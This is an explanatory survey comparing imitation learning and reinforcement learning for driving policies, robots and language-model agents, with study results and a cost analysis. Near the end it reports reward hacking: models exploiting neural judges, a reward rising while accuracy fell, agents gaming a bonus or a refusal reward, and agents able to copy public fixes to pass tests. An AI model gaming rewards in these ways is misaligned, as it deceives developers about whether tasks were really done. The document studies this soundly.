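The choice of clone also mattered. When RL started from the general clone, the agent learned to mine iron ore and make furnaces, but not to smelt the ore. When it started from the early-game clone with no penalty for departing from it, progress had stalled at logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables after 100,000 attempts. Baker and colleagues think the agent forgot later skills while it was learning to chop wood. For example, the original clone had learned from players who smelted iron, but knowing how to smelt earns no reward until the agent has iron ore and a furnace.

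### Rare dangers on the road

Driving networks learned from shifted camera images and noisy demonstrations how to correct small departures from the lane, but not how to respond when a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked car.

Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, studied such cases with over 100,000 miles of driving data from San Francisco, cut into ten-second segments. A separate model estimated how likely each segment was to lead to a collision or near miss. The researchers trained four policies on the riskiest tenth of the segments and tested them in simulation. One policy combined the cloning loss with RL, using a reward that penalized getting too close to other objects or the edge of the road.

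| Training | Failures, riskiest 1% | Failures, all segments | Progress relative to the human driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behavior cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98% |
| Imitation with practice in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 97% |
| RL alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71% |
| Behavior cloning and RL | 2.59% | 2.81% | 88% |

With the combined policy, the car hit something or left the road in 55% fewer of the riskiest segments than with plain cloning, and in 38% fewer than with imitation with practice.

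The second method, MGAIL, uses no reward for safe driving. It lets the policy drive in the simulator and trains it to make its trips resemble the recorded ones, so it also learns from the situations its own mistakes lead to. MGAIL alone achieved about half of the combined policy's improvement over cloning, so distribution shift was a large part of the clone's problem. Lu and colleagues suggest that the MGAIL policy's remaining failures included many small collisions because its training didn't explicitly penalize them.

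The combined policy covered less distance, which may explain some of its safety, and across all segments it failed slightly more often than MGAIL. However, the other cars in the simulation replayed recorded trips and couldn't react, so some collisions might not have happened with real drivers. In a sample of 40 failures per method, one of these cars ran into the combined policy's car 15 times and into MGAIL's six times.

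RL alone braked abruptly, swerved and often made little progress. Its reward said nothing about driving normally, which the combined policy learned from people.

### Learning to drive without human drivers

Later work made RL alone far more successful. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) trained a policy on 1.6 billion kilometers of simulated driving in under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. Each world in the simulator, GIGAFLOW, held up to 150 vehicles, cyclists and pedestrians, all controlled by the same network. The reward covered reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, staying in lane, obeying traffic signals and driving smoothly.

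The policy was trained without human driving data, but it beat the best specialized systems on three driving benchmarks. In its own simulator it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. It received the positions of lanes and nearby traffic directly, so the result doesn't cover the harder problem of driving from camera images.

*TerraZero* (2026) points out that self-play also removes the need to design harder situations by hand, because the traffic becomes more competent as the policy improves. But a policy can adapt too closely to copies of itself. In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* (2026), policies that almost never crashed among their copies did worse in traffic that followed fixed rules, and training for 100 billion steps didn't close the gap. GIGAFLOW reduces this problem by giving every road user different reward weights, so that some drive cautiously and a few drive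 against the flow of traffic. *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026) tried the same broad approach but did not match GIGAFLOW's performance.

Human drivers also follow conventions that a simple reward leaves out. An agent rewarded only for arriving safely could learn to drive on the wrong side of the road if all its copies do the same. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) addressed this by training a policy to imitate a small amount of human driving, then penalizing the self-play policy for departing from it, much as in AlphaStar. The only rewards were +1 for reaching the destination and −1 for a collision or leaving the road. They tested the policies among replayed human traffic and counted the collisions each policy caused.

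| Method | Human driving used | Collisions caused |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | 30 minutes | 12.5% |
| Imitation | 52 days | 1.6% |
| Self-play alone | None | 2.1% |
| Self-play with a penalty | 30 minutes | 0.7% |
| Self-play with a penalty | 3 hours | 0.6% |

Self-play with half an hour of human driving data outperformed an imitator trained on 52 days of it. The imitator had also trained in simulation, so this wasn't a comparison with plain cloning. Adding the human data made the self-play policy leave the road more often, in 1.4% of scenarios rather than 0.6%. The policy in the row for self-play alone also relied on some human data, because the simulator took its maps, starting positions and destinations from recorded traffic.

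Other researchers disagree about how much to rely on human data. *SPACeR* (2025) uses a large model of human driving to keep self-play humanlike. *SHRED* (2026) uses no human trajectories and instead gives cars, cyclists and pedestrians their own rewards and ways of moving. *TerraZero* cautions that imitation terms can keep a policy from exploring beyond what people do.

Imitation can also reduce the computing power RL needs. Training a large camera-based network by RL takes too much computation, because the network must run at each of billions of steps. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving*, Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) therefore trained a small teacher by self-play RL on simple map data. A large student then drove from simulated camera images while the teacher labeled the states it reached, as in DAgger. After the researchers adapted the student's vision to real images, it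 scored 38.5 on the HUGSIM driving benchmark, compared with 35.7 for the same design trained on human driving. On the most extreme scenarios, however, the student did worse, scoring 21.6 against 32.5.

### Robots that practice

Many recent robot policies are vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Imitation alone can work very well for them. In *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a better imitation recipe raised one model's average on LIBERO, a set of simulated object-handling tasks, from 76.5% to 97.1%.

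RL is harder to use on a physical robot, partly because someone has to measure success. Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, got a reward from the demonstrations themselves. They trained a model both to copy each action and to predict how many steps remained before the goal. If d(o, g) is the prediction for observation o and goal g, the reward for a step is

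$$r_t = d(o_t, g) - d(o_{t+1}, g)$$

Suppose a robot is about to push a peg into a socket and the model predicts it will need ten more steps. If the robot drops the peg and the prediction rises to 35, the reward is −25. A very low prediction counts as success and ends the attempt, so one person can supervise several robots as they practice.

Ghasemipour and colleagues report that robots pushing blocks around a table improved from 45% to 75% success after practice equal to 10% of the robot time already spent on demonstrations. Collecting eight times as many demonstrations raised success only to 60%. In a simple navigation example, the demonstrations visited five unnecessary waypoints before the goal. A model trained to imitate them copied the detours, but practice soon led to nearly direct routes. They also report that robots learned skills well outside the demonstrations.

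The prediction estimates how long the demonstrator would need from the current situation, so this method resembles AggreVaTe, which used an expert's remaining cost. Each action also gets credit for later rewards, discounted by a factor of 0.9 per step, so the method isn't fully myopic.

In *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (2025), the robotics company Physical Intelligence trained a robot on demonstrations, its own attempts and corrections from people. The method, RECAP, first trains a model to predict how well an attempt will go. According to *ExToken* (2026), it then labels actions by whether they turned out better than expected and trains the policy by supervised learning with that label as an input. After training, the robot can generate actions with the label set to "better". Outcomes therefore shape what the policy learns, as they do with filtered demonstrations. On some of the hardest tasks, including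 folding laundry and making espresso, RECAP more than doubled the rate of work and roughly halved failures.

Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compare the two stages most directly in *AgenticRoboRL*. They trained a 9-billion-parameter language model to plan for a robot by calling existing movement skills and reading the results, for up to 100 turns. The model first copied successful attempts by a 27-billion-parameter teacher, then practiced with a reward only for completing the task. They tested it on two versions of LIBERO, one with swapped objects or changed instructions and another that also varied conditions such as lighting and camera angle.

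| Test | Original model | After imitation | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-PRO | 18.1% | 65.1% | 71.0% |
| LIBERO-Plus | 19.2% | 66.7% | 72.2% |

Imitation produced about nine tenths of the total gain on both tests. Of 800 attempts on LIBERO-PRO, the final model, after RL, succeeded in 121 where the imitator had failed, but failed in 74 where the imitator had succeeded. The teacher had scored 74.0% with notes from earlier attempts and 57.9% without them. The student was tested without notes, so it had apparently learned some of their contents from the demonstrations.

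### When chance never reaches the reward

Imitation worked best when demonstrations covered most of the situations the agent would face. The robot planner, for example, mainly had to learn to use a fixed set of skills. RL helped much more in Minecraft, where an agent needs many skills in the right order, and in risky traffic, which recordings show less often. In Go, RL also found moves that no demonstration contained.

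But RL needs some successes to learn from. Suppose a task has six stages and gives a reward only at the end. A random policy that completes each stage 1% of the time finishes once in a trillion attempts, while a clone that completes each stage 30% of the time finishes about 730 times in a million. The clone is still a poor agent, but it gives RL hundreds of successful attempts to reinforce. Rewarding each stage separately helps only if the agent can reach the first one, and in Minecraft the random policy couldn't.

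Go avoids this problem because even a game between random players has a winner. A random driver also gets feedback quickly, because it soon crashes. StarCraft games have winners too, but AlphaStar had no search to test a strategy before committing to it, and a half-learned strategy usually loses. However, the StarCraft agent without human data trained for only 10 billion steps, while GIGAFLOW's policy trained on more than a trillion. The experiment shows how much human data helped at 10 billion steps, but not whether RL alone would have caught up with more training.

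## Why reinforcement learning was added to language-model agents

Developers of language-model agents mostly train them with imitation first and RL afterwards, as AlphaStar's developers did. Imitation alone can produce an agent that works usefully for hundreds of turns, so adding RL needs a justification, especially since RL weakens the safety argument for imitation.

### What a reward offers that demonstrations don't

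The Chinese laboratory DeepSeek made the best-known case for reinforcement learning in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), its report on a model trained to reason about mathematics and code. DeepSeek argued that written human reasoning is expensive to collect and that a model that copies it is "inherently capped" by the people who wrote it. It therefore trained one version, R1-Zero, by applying only reinforcement learning to a pretrained model. The reward depended on the final answer and the format, but not on the reasoning in between.

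Over about 5.3 million attempts, the model's accuracy on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers also grew longer and began to include checks and changes of approach, which no demonstration in this stage had shown. But the pretraining text very likely contained examples of people doing both, and a model answers these problems in one response, without commands that change files.

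With reinforcement learning (RL), a verifier can replace the expert in training an agent. For example, a developer who has a project's tests can train an agent on a bug that nobody has been recorded fixing. Like DAgger, RL trains the agent in the states it reaches by itself, but it doesn't need an expert to label them. RL also makes the actions in failed attempts less likely, whereas rejection sampling discards those attempts. It reinforces any method that works, including one that no demonstrator used and that cloning would penalize.

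An experiment with weak teachers shows how much copying can hold a student back. In *Guide, Then Let Go*, Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained small Qwen2.5 models with RL and used them as teachers for larger ones. The tasks were text simulations of household chores, online shopping and science experiments. Every student learned from the outcome reward. For some students, the teacher also graded each token they produced, as in on-policy distillation. The table gives average success rates.

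| Teacher and student | Teacher | Reward only | Reward and permanent grades | Reward and temporary grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B and 7B | 40.9% | 53.0% | 39.1% | 64.8% |
| 1.5B and 14B | 40.9% | 61.9% | 40.9% | 66.3% |
| 3B and 7B | 50.8% | 53.0% | 51.2% | 64.7% |

Students that kept receiving grades all finished within two points of their teacher, even though they were also rewarded for doing better. For the last column, the researchers reduced the weight of the grades as the student caught up and removed them once it matched the teacher. A weak teacher was useful early in training but harmful later. The result doesn't show that a strong teacher would hold a student back in the same way.

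### One update of GRPO

DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which has since become a standard choice for agents.

1. The agent attempts the task four times from the same starting point.
2. The verifier runs the tests. One attempt passes and three fail, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0.
3. The algorithm subtracts the group's average, 0.25, from each reward and divides by the group's standard deviation, 0.433. The result is called the *advantage*:

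$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

where G is the number of attempts. The successful attempt has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has −0.58.

4. Every token the agent wrote gets the advantage of its attempt. Training raises the probability of tokens in the successful attempt and lowers it in the other three.
5. A limit keeps the update small. With a typical setting of 0.2, the objective gives no further credit once a token from the successful attempt has become 1.2 times as likely as when the agent wrote it. For a failed attempt, the limit is 0.8 times. Many developers add a penalty for departing from an earlier policy, like the one AlphaStar used.

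The four advantages add up to zero, so training on all four attempts has roughly no net effect on the likelihood of the file search that begins each one. Training on the one success alone would have made that search more likely.

Dividing by the standard deviation also gives rare successes more weight. A single success among sixteen attempts has an advantage of +3.87.

If all four attempts fail, every reward equals the average and every advantage is zero, so the agent learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all four succeed.

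### What imitation does first

An agent that solves a task 1% of the time will fail all sixteen attempts in 85% of groups, which wastes those groups. If supervised fine-tuning (SFT) raises its success rate to 10%, only 19% of groups are wasted. Developers give this as their main reason for starting with demonstrations.

Raoof and colleagues tested reinforcement learning (RL) on an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, with and without supervised fine-tuning (SFT) first. Without SFT, RL raised the model's average on three agent benchmarks only from 2.7% to 3.6%. SFT on 10,000 demonstrations brought the average to 15.1%, and RL then raised it to 21.7%. They argue that lightly trained students gain the most from RL, but they ran RL only after no SFT or moderate SFT, so the comparison doesn't show whether a more thoroughly trained student would have gained less.

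DeepSeek also needed SFT because R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and its training had done little for writing or general questions. DeepSeek trained the released model, R1, first with SFT on examples of readable, conversational reasoning, then with RL, then with SFT on successful attempts and general text, and finally with more RL. According to Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the first examples came from R1-Zero, after heavy filtering, so the first SFT stage imitated a model trained with RL. Lambert also writes that the larger Qwen 3 models followed much the same recipe.

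Newer recipes combine the stages in other ways. *Motif 3* (2026), from Motif Technologies, describes a 314-billion-parameter model first trained with SFT on general data and complete agent trajectories. The developers then trained six specialist copies with GRPO. The specialist for command-line work, for example, had up to 100 turns and an hour per task, and got a reward of 1 or 0 at the end. Before starting, the developers ran the model on each candidate task four to eight times and dropped tasks it never solved or solved too consistently.

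They trained a seventh specialist, for software engineering, using only SFT on attempts that passed the tests. They then used on-policy distillation to transfer the skills of all seven into one model. The software tasks had a verifier, so having one doesn't by itself lead developers to choose RL.

In current practice, developers use imitation after RL or in place of it, as well as to prepare a model for RL. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a family of open models that includes both of the first two cases. The largest model, which has 375 billion parameters, went through RL and then SFT on trajectories generated mainly by DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi K3. For much of the SFT stage, the developers didn't filter these trajectories for correctness. Two other models in the family had SFT but no RL.

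### Practicing from failed attempts

In *ReTerm*, Xie, Feng and colleagues (2026) measured what each stage contributed to an agent that works in a terminal. They started with Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, and had it attempt a large set of tasks. Whenever it failed, they saved the complete state of its virtual machine.

A stronger model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, then took over from the saved state. It was told that the attempt had failed but not which hidden tests it had failed, so it had to find the problem itself. The researchers kept a repair only if it passed the tests, used valid commands, respected the task's constraints and didn't repeat the same failing command. This left about 10,000 repairs. They used 6,000 for SFT, training the student only on the teacher's continuation, with its own failed attempt as context, and set aside 4,000 tasks for RL.

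A fixed set of repairs becomes outdated as the agent improves, because it stops making some mistakes and starts making others. Xie and colleagues therefore changed the RL stage as well. Each update used eight groups of attempts at fresh tasks and two groups that began from a recent failure. In a recovery group, the agent started with the files as it had left them, read its own history, and made sixteen attempts to complete the task. GRPO compared these attempts with one another. A queue stored unused failures so that recovery practice could continue when a batch produced few new ones.

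Terminal-Bench 2.0 has 89 tasks, so the percentages correspond to small numbers of solved tasks:

| Training | Success | Tasks solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20.2% | 18 |
| SFT on repairs | 25.8% | 23 |
| Ordinary GRPO | 28.0% | 25 |
| GRPO with recovery groups | 34.8% | 31 |

Ordinary GRPO beat SFT by two tasks, which could easily be chance. The recovery groups added six more, so the choice of states to practice in seems to have mattered more than adding a reward.

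Credit assignment is a plausible reason, since ordinary GRPO penalizes the sensible steps of a failed attempt along with the bad ones. The attempts in a recovery group are identical up to the failure, so any difference in their rewards must come from what the agent did afterward.

During recovery practice, the agent was told that its previous attempt had failed. On the benchmark, it started each task from scratch and got no such warning. It still recovered more often than the agent trained with ordinary GRPO in all five of the researchers' error categories. But it recovered at most 32% of the time in every category except mistakes in using commands.

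### Longer projects and shorter puzzles

In *Marathoner*, Zhang, Ou and colleagues (2026) used SFT and RL to train the same base model on much longer tasks. They built 100,000 tasks from pull requests, which are proposed changes to public software projects. Half of these changes added more than 1,000 lines of code. Kimi K3 attempted 53,000 tasks in each of three harnesses, and the 40,820 attempts that passed every test became the SFT data.

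RL training then used 8,000 tasks. In 3,000 of them, the agent had to complete five unrelated jobs in different projects, and it got the main reward only if all the tests passed. It could also earn a bonus of 0.5 if a language-model judge found an exceptionally valuable step in the second half of the attempt, such as repairing an important hidden bug.

| Benchmark | Original model | After SFT | After RL | Share of the gain from RL |
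|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierSWE (very hard technical projects) | 10.2 | 18.2 | 26.4 | 51% |
| NL2Repo (building whole repositories) | 17.9 | 23.8 | 34.7 | 65% |
| SWE-Marathon (long software projects) | 0 | 2.9 | 8.2 | 65% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 27.3 | 49.7 | 57.2 | 25% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 43.8 | 58.4 | 77.5 | 57% |

The finished agent averaged 426 steps on FrontierSWE and 105 on Terminal-Bench. RL supplied half of the gain on FrontierSWE and a quarter on Terminal-Bench, which suggests that imitation falls further short on longer tasks. But RL also supplied more than half of the gain on SWE-bench Verified, where many tasks are fairly short bug fixes, so length can't be the whole explanation. The RL tasks also included at least 5,000 that were new to the model, and SFT on successful attempts at those tasks might have produced some of the same improvement.

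RL tasks don't have to resemble the work the agent will do. Raoof and colleagues trained their 8-billion-parameter agent on eight sources of tasks, holding everything else fixed. They used a relative of GRPO that compares each attempt with the average of the others. If one of four attempts succeeds, it gets a weight of +1 and each failure gets −1/3.

The best source of RL tasks was a collection of programming puzzles, each solved by writing a single Python function. The agent never had to navigate a project during this training, yet its score on a 100-issue sample of SWE-bench Verified rose from 23.7% to 35.7%. RL on SWE-smith's artificial bugs, which had been the best source of tasks for SFT, left the three-benchmark average unchanged at 15.1%.

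After practicing on puzzles, the agent spent less time in loops of thinking and searching, and settled into a short routine of exploring, patching and submitting. The researchers picked this source of practice because it led to the best scores on these benchmarks, so the gain of 6.6 points is probably overstated. However, their repeated runs differ by only about two points on average, which is too little to explain a gain that large.

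### When a reward adds nothing

RL does not always help. Gan, Cai and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter agent to click, type and navigate on simple web pages (*A Learning-Rate-Gated Failure of GRPO in a Small Language and Vision-Language Model*, 2026). After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the agent succeeded in 49.1% of test episodes on 11 tasks. They then ran GRPO, an RL algorithm, 18 times with different settings. The best run scored 3.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval that reached down to zero.

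The same software did raise success on ten other tasks, from 20% to 42%. Gan and colleagues chose these tasks because the agent succeeded more often when it sampled its actions than when it always took the most likely one. On one of them, drawing a line, sampled actions succeeded more than half the time, while the most likely actions never did. On the first 11 tasks, the most likely actions succeeded 49% of the time and sampled ones between 32% and 38%. They conclude that RL helps only where sampled actions already succeed more often than the most likely ones, and advise developers to check this before using RL.

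The test may have contributed to the negative result. GRPO raises the success rate of sampled actions, but the researchers scored each agent on its most likely actions. RL could have made the agents more reliable when their actions were sampled without changing that score.

Gan and colleagues recommend better supervision for an agent that is already competent. In a pilot with five tasks and 30 episodes, training on expert demonstrations raised an untrained model from 15 successes (50%) to 24 (80%), and RL brought no improvement from any starting point. The pilot shows that demonstrations help a model that hasn't yet seen any, which is different from improving a competent one.

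Results from larger open agents also seem to support imitation. Raoof and colleagues compared six agents built on Qwen3-32B across seven benchmarks. The four trained by SFT averaged between 28.1% and 44.8%, while the two trained by RL averaged 26.9% and 26.7%. The original model averaged 22.8%.

The comparison between the SFT and RL agents is a poor test of the two methods. The SFT agents had between 18,000 and 264,000 training examples, and the RL agents had 4,500 each. These counts aren't directly comparable, because an SFT example is one finished trajectory while an RL example is a task that the agent attempts repeatedly. The best SFT agent also learned from a stronger teacher, GLM-4.7. The comparison does show that a developer with a good teacher can make substantial progress before needing RL.

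### New abilities or sharper choices?

Gan's result belongs to a wider dispute about whether RL teaches a model anything or only makes it choose more reliably among things it could already do. Critics of RL usually measure this with *pass@k*, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a single attempt succeeds with probability p, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves each of two problems 5% of the time. After RL, it solves the first 90% of the time and never solves the second. With one attempt per problem, the average success rate rises from 5% to 45%. With 64 attempts, the base model has a 96% chance of solving each problem, while the RL model still solves only the first. RL has made the model far more useful but narrowed what it can do. Gan and colleagues cite evidence from Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) that RL often fails to help a model solve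 problems it couldn't already solve through repeated sampling.

*Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a finding that penalizing wrong answers, without rewarding right ones, often works as well as ordinary reinforcement learning (RL). Making wrong answers less likely leaves more probability for alternatives that were already plausible under the model. The paper also describes a method that alternates RL with supervised fine-tuning on the hardest questions, so that the model can acquire abilities that RL alone wouldn't give it.

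Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, likewise argues that RL sharpens the abilities a model already has and does not add new ones. Verma used RL to train a 14-billion-parameter model on real software bugs. The runs collapsed at first, and the model still learned nothing once they were stable. Verma then turned to on-policy distillation from a stronger teacher.

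On long tasks, however, it is hard to distinguish sharpening an existing ability from adding a new one. Suppose an agent chooses a workable command 90% of the time at each step and can't recover from a bad one. It finishes 4% of 30-step tasks and would need about 50 trillion attempts to finish one 300-step task. If RL raises the rate to 99%, the agent finishes 74% of the short tasks and 5% of the long ones. The agent could already take each of these steps before RL, but no feasible amount of sampling would have completed the long tasks.

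RL needs some successes to learn from, so it has to begin with tasks that the agent sometimes finishes. Each improvement then allows the agent to finish slightly harder ones. On SWE-Marathon, the score rose from 0 to 2.9 with imitation and then to 8.2 with RL. This fits the pattern but doesn't prove it, because the original model might have solved some of those projects given many more attempts.

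AlphaGo Zero found strategies absent from human play, but a language-model agent usually has neither its search nor games that always produce a winner. The evidence from Go therefore shows more about what is possible than about what current agents have learned. "Sharpening" describes the result of RL well for a short task that the base model solves once in twenty attempts, but it understates the practical change for a project of several hundred steps.

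### Transfer and forgetting

Many researchers expect reinforcement learning to generalize better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Huang and colleagues, citing a comparison by Chu and colleagues (2025), say that models trained with SFT tend to memorize patterns particular to the expert, so what they learn transfers poorly to unfamiliar tasks.

The form of the loss suggests why. Jiang and colleagues write the SFT gradient as a policy gradient in which the only rewarded answer is the demonstrated one, with a reward of

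$$\frac{1}{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}$$

where x is the task and y the demonstrated answer. If the student would have written that answer once in a thousand tries, its implied reward is 1,000. An answer it would have written half the time gets only 2. SFT therefore pushes hardest toward text that is least like the student's own, including quirks of the expert that have nothing to do with solving the task. One proposed remedy multiplies the loss for each token by the probability the student gives it, which cancels the effect.

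RL trains a model on answers it already produces, so it should tend to disturb the model's other behavior less than imitation does, but the results for agents are mixed. On five benchmarks that Raoof and colleagues did not use during development, their 8-billion-parameter agent averaged 30.0% after 10,000 demonstrations and 5,000 RL tasks, and 28.4% after 100,000 demonstrations without RL. The RL-trained agent was better at calling functions and analyzing company filings, but worse at working with patient records.

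RL therefore did about as well with far fewer demonstrations, which is valuable, but it generalized only slightly better. Among the 32-billion-parameter agents, the two trained by RL averaged 26.5% and 27.9% on the same five benchmarks, compared with 24.6% for the original model and 46.7% for the best SFT agent.

Those agents also show that RL doesn't prevent forgetting. On a set of hard programming exercises, one RL-trained agent scored 17.3%, down from the original model's 28.9%. The largest drop among the four SFT agents was to 24.9%. None of these comparisons uses the same tasks and the same amount of information for both methods, so they can't establish which method causes less forgetting in general.

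Training that combines SFT and RL can transfer well. Xie's agent improved by 6.7 to 12.4 points on Terminal-Bench with three harnesses it hadn't trained with. It also solved 28 of the 30 2025 AIME problems, compared with 22 for the original model, although its training consisted of terminal tasks. The researchers ran these tests only on the finished agent, so the separate contributions of SFT and RL are unknown.

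### What RL brings with it

RL is less stable than SFT. In Gan's web agent, a learning rate of 0.000003 changed almost nothing, 0.00001 cut success from 49% to 33%, and 0.00002 reduced it to zero. The agents had begun to write invalid commands. At the highest rate, adding a penalty for departing from the SFT policy prevented the collapse, but the agent's results in the test episodes were then exactly the same as before RL.

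A reward also has to measure what the developer wants. DeepSeek avoided using neural networks to judge reasoning because it had seen models learn to exploit such judges in large RL runs. It had no alternative for judging general helpfulness, but it used a neural judge only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates because it found that more updates with one could lead to *reward hacking*, in which a model raises its score without doing the task better. Verma reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell.

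Agents can also exploit extra rewards for good behavior along the way. Marathoner's bonus would also go to an agent that postponed an important repair until the second half of its attempt. Raising the bonus from 0.5 to 0.8 lowered the FrontierSWE score from 26.4 to 24.1, and the researchers suspect that in some attempts the agent had begun to neglect the correctness of the final code. Motif's developers wanted a model that admits when it doesn't know, so they gave a third of the full reward for an honest refusal to answer. They then had to give no reward for unfinished answers, because otherwise the model could have earned that third by never finishing an answer.

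Reward hacking isn't inevitable. Gan and colleagues looked for agents that ended tasks early to game the reward and found almost none. But developers still have to check for it, because an agent can pass a test without really solving the task. The developers of K2-Horizon checked for this by auditing their largest model's successful attempts on a command-line benchmark.

An agent may be able to copy the answer to a task built from public software, because the accepted solution is often online. When Motif's developers collected successful attempts for SFT, they removed those in which the agent had retrieved or reproduced the official fix. Marathoner's agents also practiced on public pull requests and had internet access, so an agent that downloaded the accepted change could have passed every test and earned the full reward for correctness.

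## What demonstrations cost compared with rewards

A developer who wants an agent to fix more kinds of bugs can pay an expert to fix some for it to imitate, or pay for tests and let the agent try until it passes them. Which is cheaper depends mainly on whether the expert is a person or a model and how many attempts the agent needs.

### What the money buys

The main expense in collecting demonstrations is the expert's time or the teacher model's computing time. Developers also need software that records every step, and they pay for trajectories they later discard. Records also go out of date, for instance when a shop redesigns its website.

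Rewards require an environment that developers can reset, a verifier for each task and computing time for many attempts. Verifiers also need maintenance. For a newsletter of the research institute Epoch AI, Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people who build or buy RL environments. The interviewees consistently said resistance to reward hacking was the most important mark of quality, and one founder said achieving it takes many rounds of revision. Even established tests can be faulty. According to Huxiu's *AI 数据公司凶猛* (2026), OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, and a check of 138 of its problems found serious faults in 59.4%.

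Developers can pay experts to grade a model's work as well as to demonstrate tasks. Mercor, a company that supplies professionals to AI developers, hired 30,000 contractors in 2025. Fortune (2026) describes them using detailed rubrics to grade an AI system's attempts at tasks such as drafting a legal brief.

### Market prices

In October 2026, recruiters were offering lawyers up to $400 an hour to help train AI systems, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), which cites Bloomberg. Mercor passes about two thirds of its revenue on to contractors, according to 茄子's *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (2026), which cites The Information, so developers who hire experts through Mercor pay about 1.5 times what the experts earn.

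Developers can also buy finished records or environments. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reports that OpenAI bought hundreds of website clones for agents to practice on. The table shows Huxiu's prices converted from yuan.

| Purchase | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Hour of a lawyer's work | Up to $400 | PYMNTS |
| Hour of a condensed-matter physicist's work | $170 | PYMNTS |
| Hour of a software engineer's work | Up to $120 | PYMNTS |
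| Average hour on Mercor | $86 | Fortune |
| Record of a person's behavior in an application | $150 to $440 | Huxiu |
| Record of professional work with every step | About $1,500 | Huxiu |
| RL task with its grader | $200 to $2,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Clone of a website | About $20,000 | SemiAnalysis |
| Clone of a complex product such as Slack | About $300,000 | Barber and Denain |

A cloned website is less expensive than it looks, because it can support hundreds of tasks. A $20,000 website with 200 tasks adds $100 to the cost of each task. Exclusive rights to an environment cost four to five times as much as shared rights.

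For robots, machine time is a more useful measure than dollars for comparing demonstrations with practice. In Ghasemipour's block-pushing experiment, a little practice produced more improvement per hour of machine time than many more demonstrations did.

Laboratories' spending on demonstrations and on rewards is hard to separate because the same companies sell both. Barber and Denain cite a September 2025 report that Anthropic had discussed spending over $1 billion on RL environments in the following year. Mercor's revenue in the first half of 2026 was $614 million, about 91% of it from developers of foundation models. In July it bought Deeptune, which builds RL environments (Riley 2026, *Mercor buys Deeptune to build training environments for AI agents*). The six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data companies, according to EconoTimes' *Reports Link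 U.S. Data Vendors to Chinese AI Lab Training*, but the figure doesn't separate environments from other data. All these sums are small compared with OpenAI's projected spending on research computing in 2026, which Barber and Denain put at roughly $19 billion.

### A break-even formula

Let n be the number of usable demonstrations per task and D the price of each. Let V be the cost of the environment and verifier per task, k the number of attempts the agent makes, and A the price of running and scoring one attempt. The two routes cost the same when

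$$nD = V + kA \quad\Rightarrow\quad k^{*} = \frac{nD - V}{A}$$

RL is cheaper if the agent needs fewer than k* attempts. D has to include the cost of rejected demonstrations. For example, if a teacher's attempt costs $1.50 and 39% pass, as in the SWE-smith dataset, each usable demonstration costs $3.85.

The first case is a coding task that already has working tests, so V is zero. In *Cheap RL tasks will waste compute*, Mechanize, which sells environments, estimates that an attempt takes about 100,000 tokens and uses a price of $15 per million, so A is about $1.50. If an engineer needs two hours to fix the bug and record the work, at $120 an hour plus the agency's share, the demonstration costs $360.

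The second case is a legal memo that only a lawyer can judge. Assume that one lawyer spends five hours writing it and another spends an hour checking it. At $600 an hour, including the agency's share, the demonstration costs $3,600. Assume also that a lawyer takes 15 minutes to grade one of the agent's memos, which costs $150. Alternatively, a lawyer might spend four hours writing a rubric that a model can apply for $1 per memo.

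The table assumes one demonstration per task. The last column gives the cost of 64 attempts, because some of Barber and Denain's interviewees want at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts before they use a task.

| Task and method | Demonstration | Verifier | One scored attempt | Break-even attempts | RL with 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, engineer demonstrates | $360 | $0 | $1.50 | 240 | $96 |
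| Coding, teacher model demonstrates | $3.85 | $0 | $1.50 | 2.6 | $96 |
| Legal memo, lawyer grades each attempt | $3,600 | $0 | $151.50 | 24 | $9,696 |
| Legal memo, model applies a lawyer's rubric | $3,600 | $2,400 | $2.50 | 480 | $2,560 |

For coding, RL costs much less than demonstrations from an engineer and much more than demonstrations from a teacher model. For the memo, demonstrations are cheaper than RL if a lawyer has to read every attempt. A lower wage for the lawyer would hardly change this, because both methods pay for the lawyer's time, and six hours of writing and checking cost the same as 24 gradings of 15 minutes each. Grading with a rubric instead makes RL cheaper, provided the agent doesn't learn to satisfy the rubric with a bad memo.

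The price of RL is the least certain input. One estimate on Redwood Research's blog puts the computing cost of a hard software task at $10 to $1,000, though a commenter there thought this was 10 or 100 times too low. Mechanize expected the cost to reach a few thousand dollars within a year. At the $2,400 per task that Barber and Denain cite, RL on one task would cost as much as six or seven of the engineer's demonstrations.

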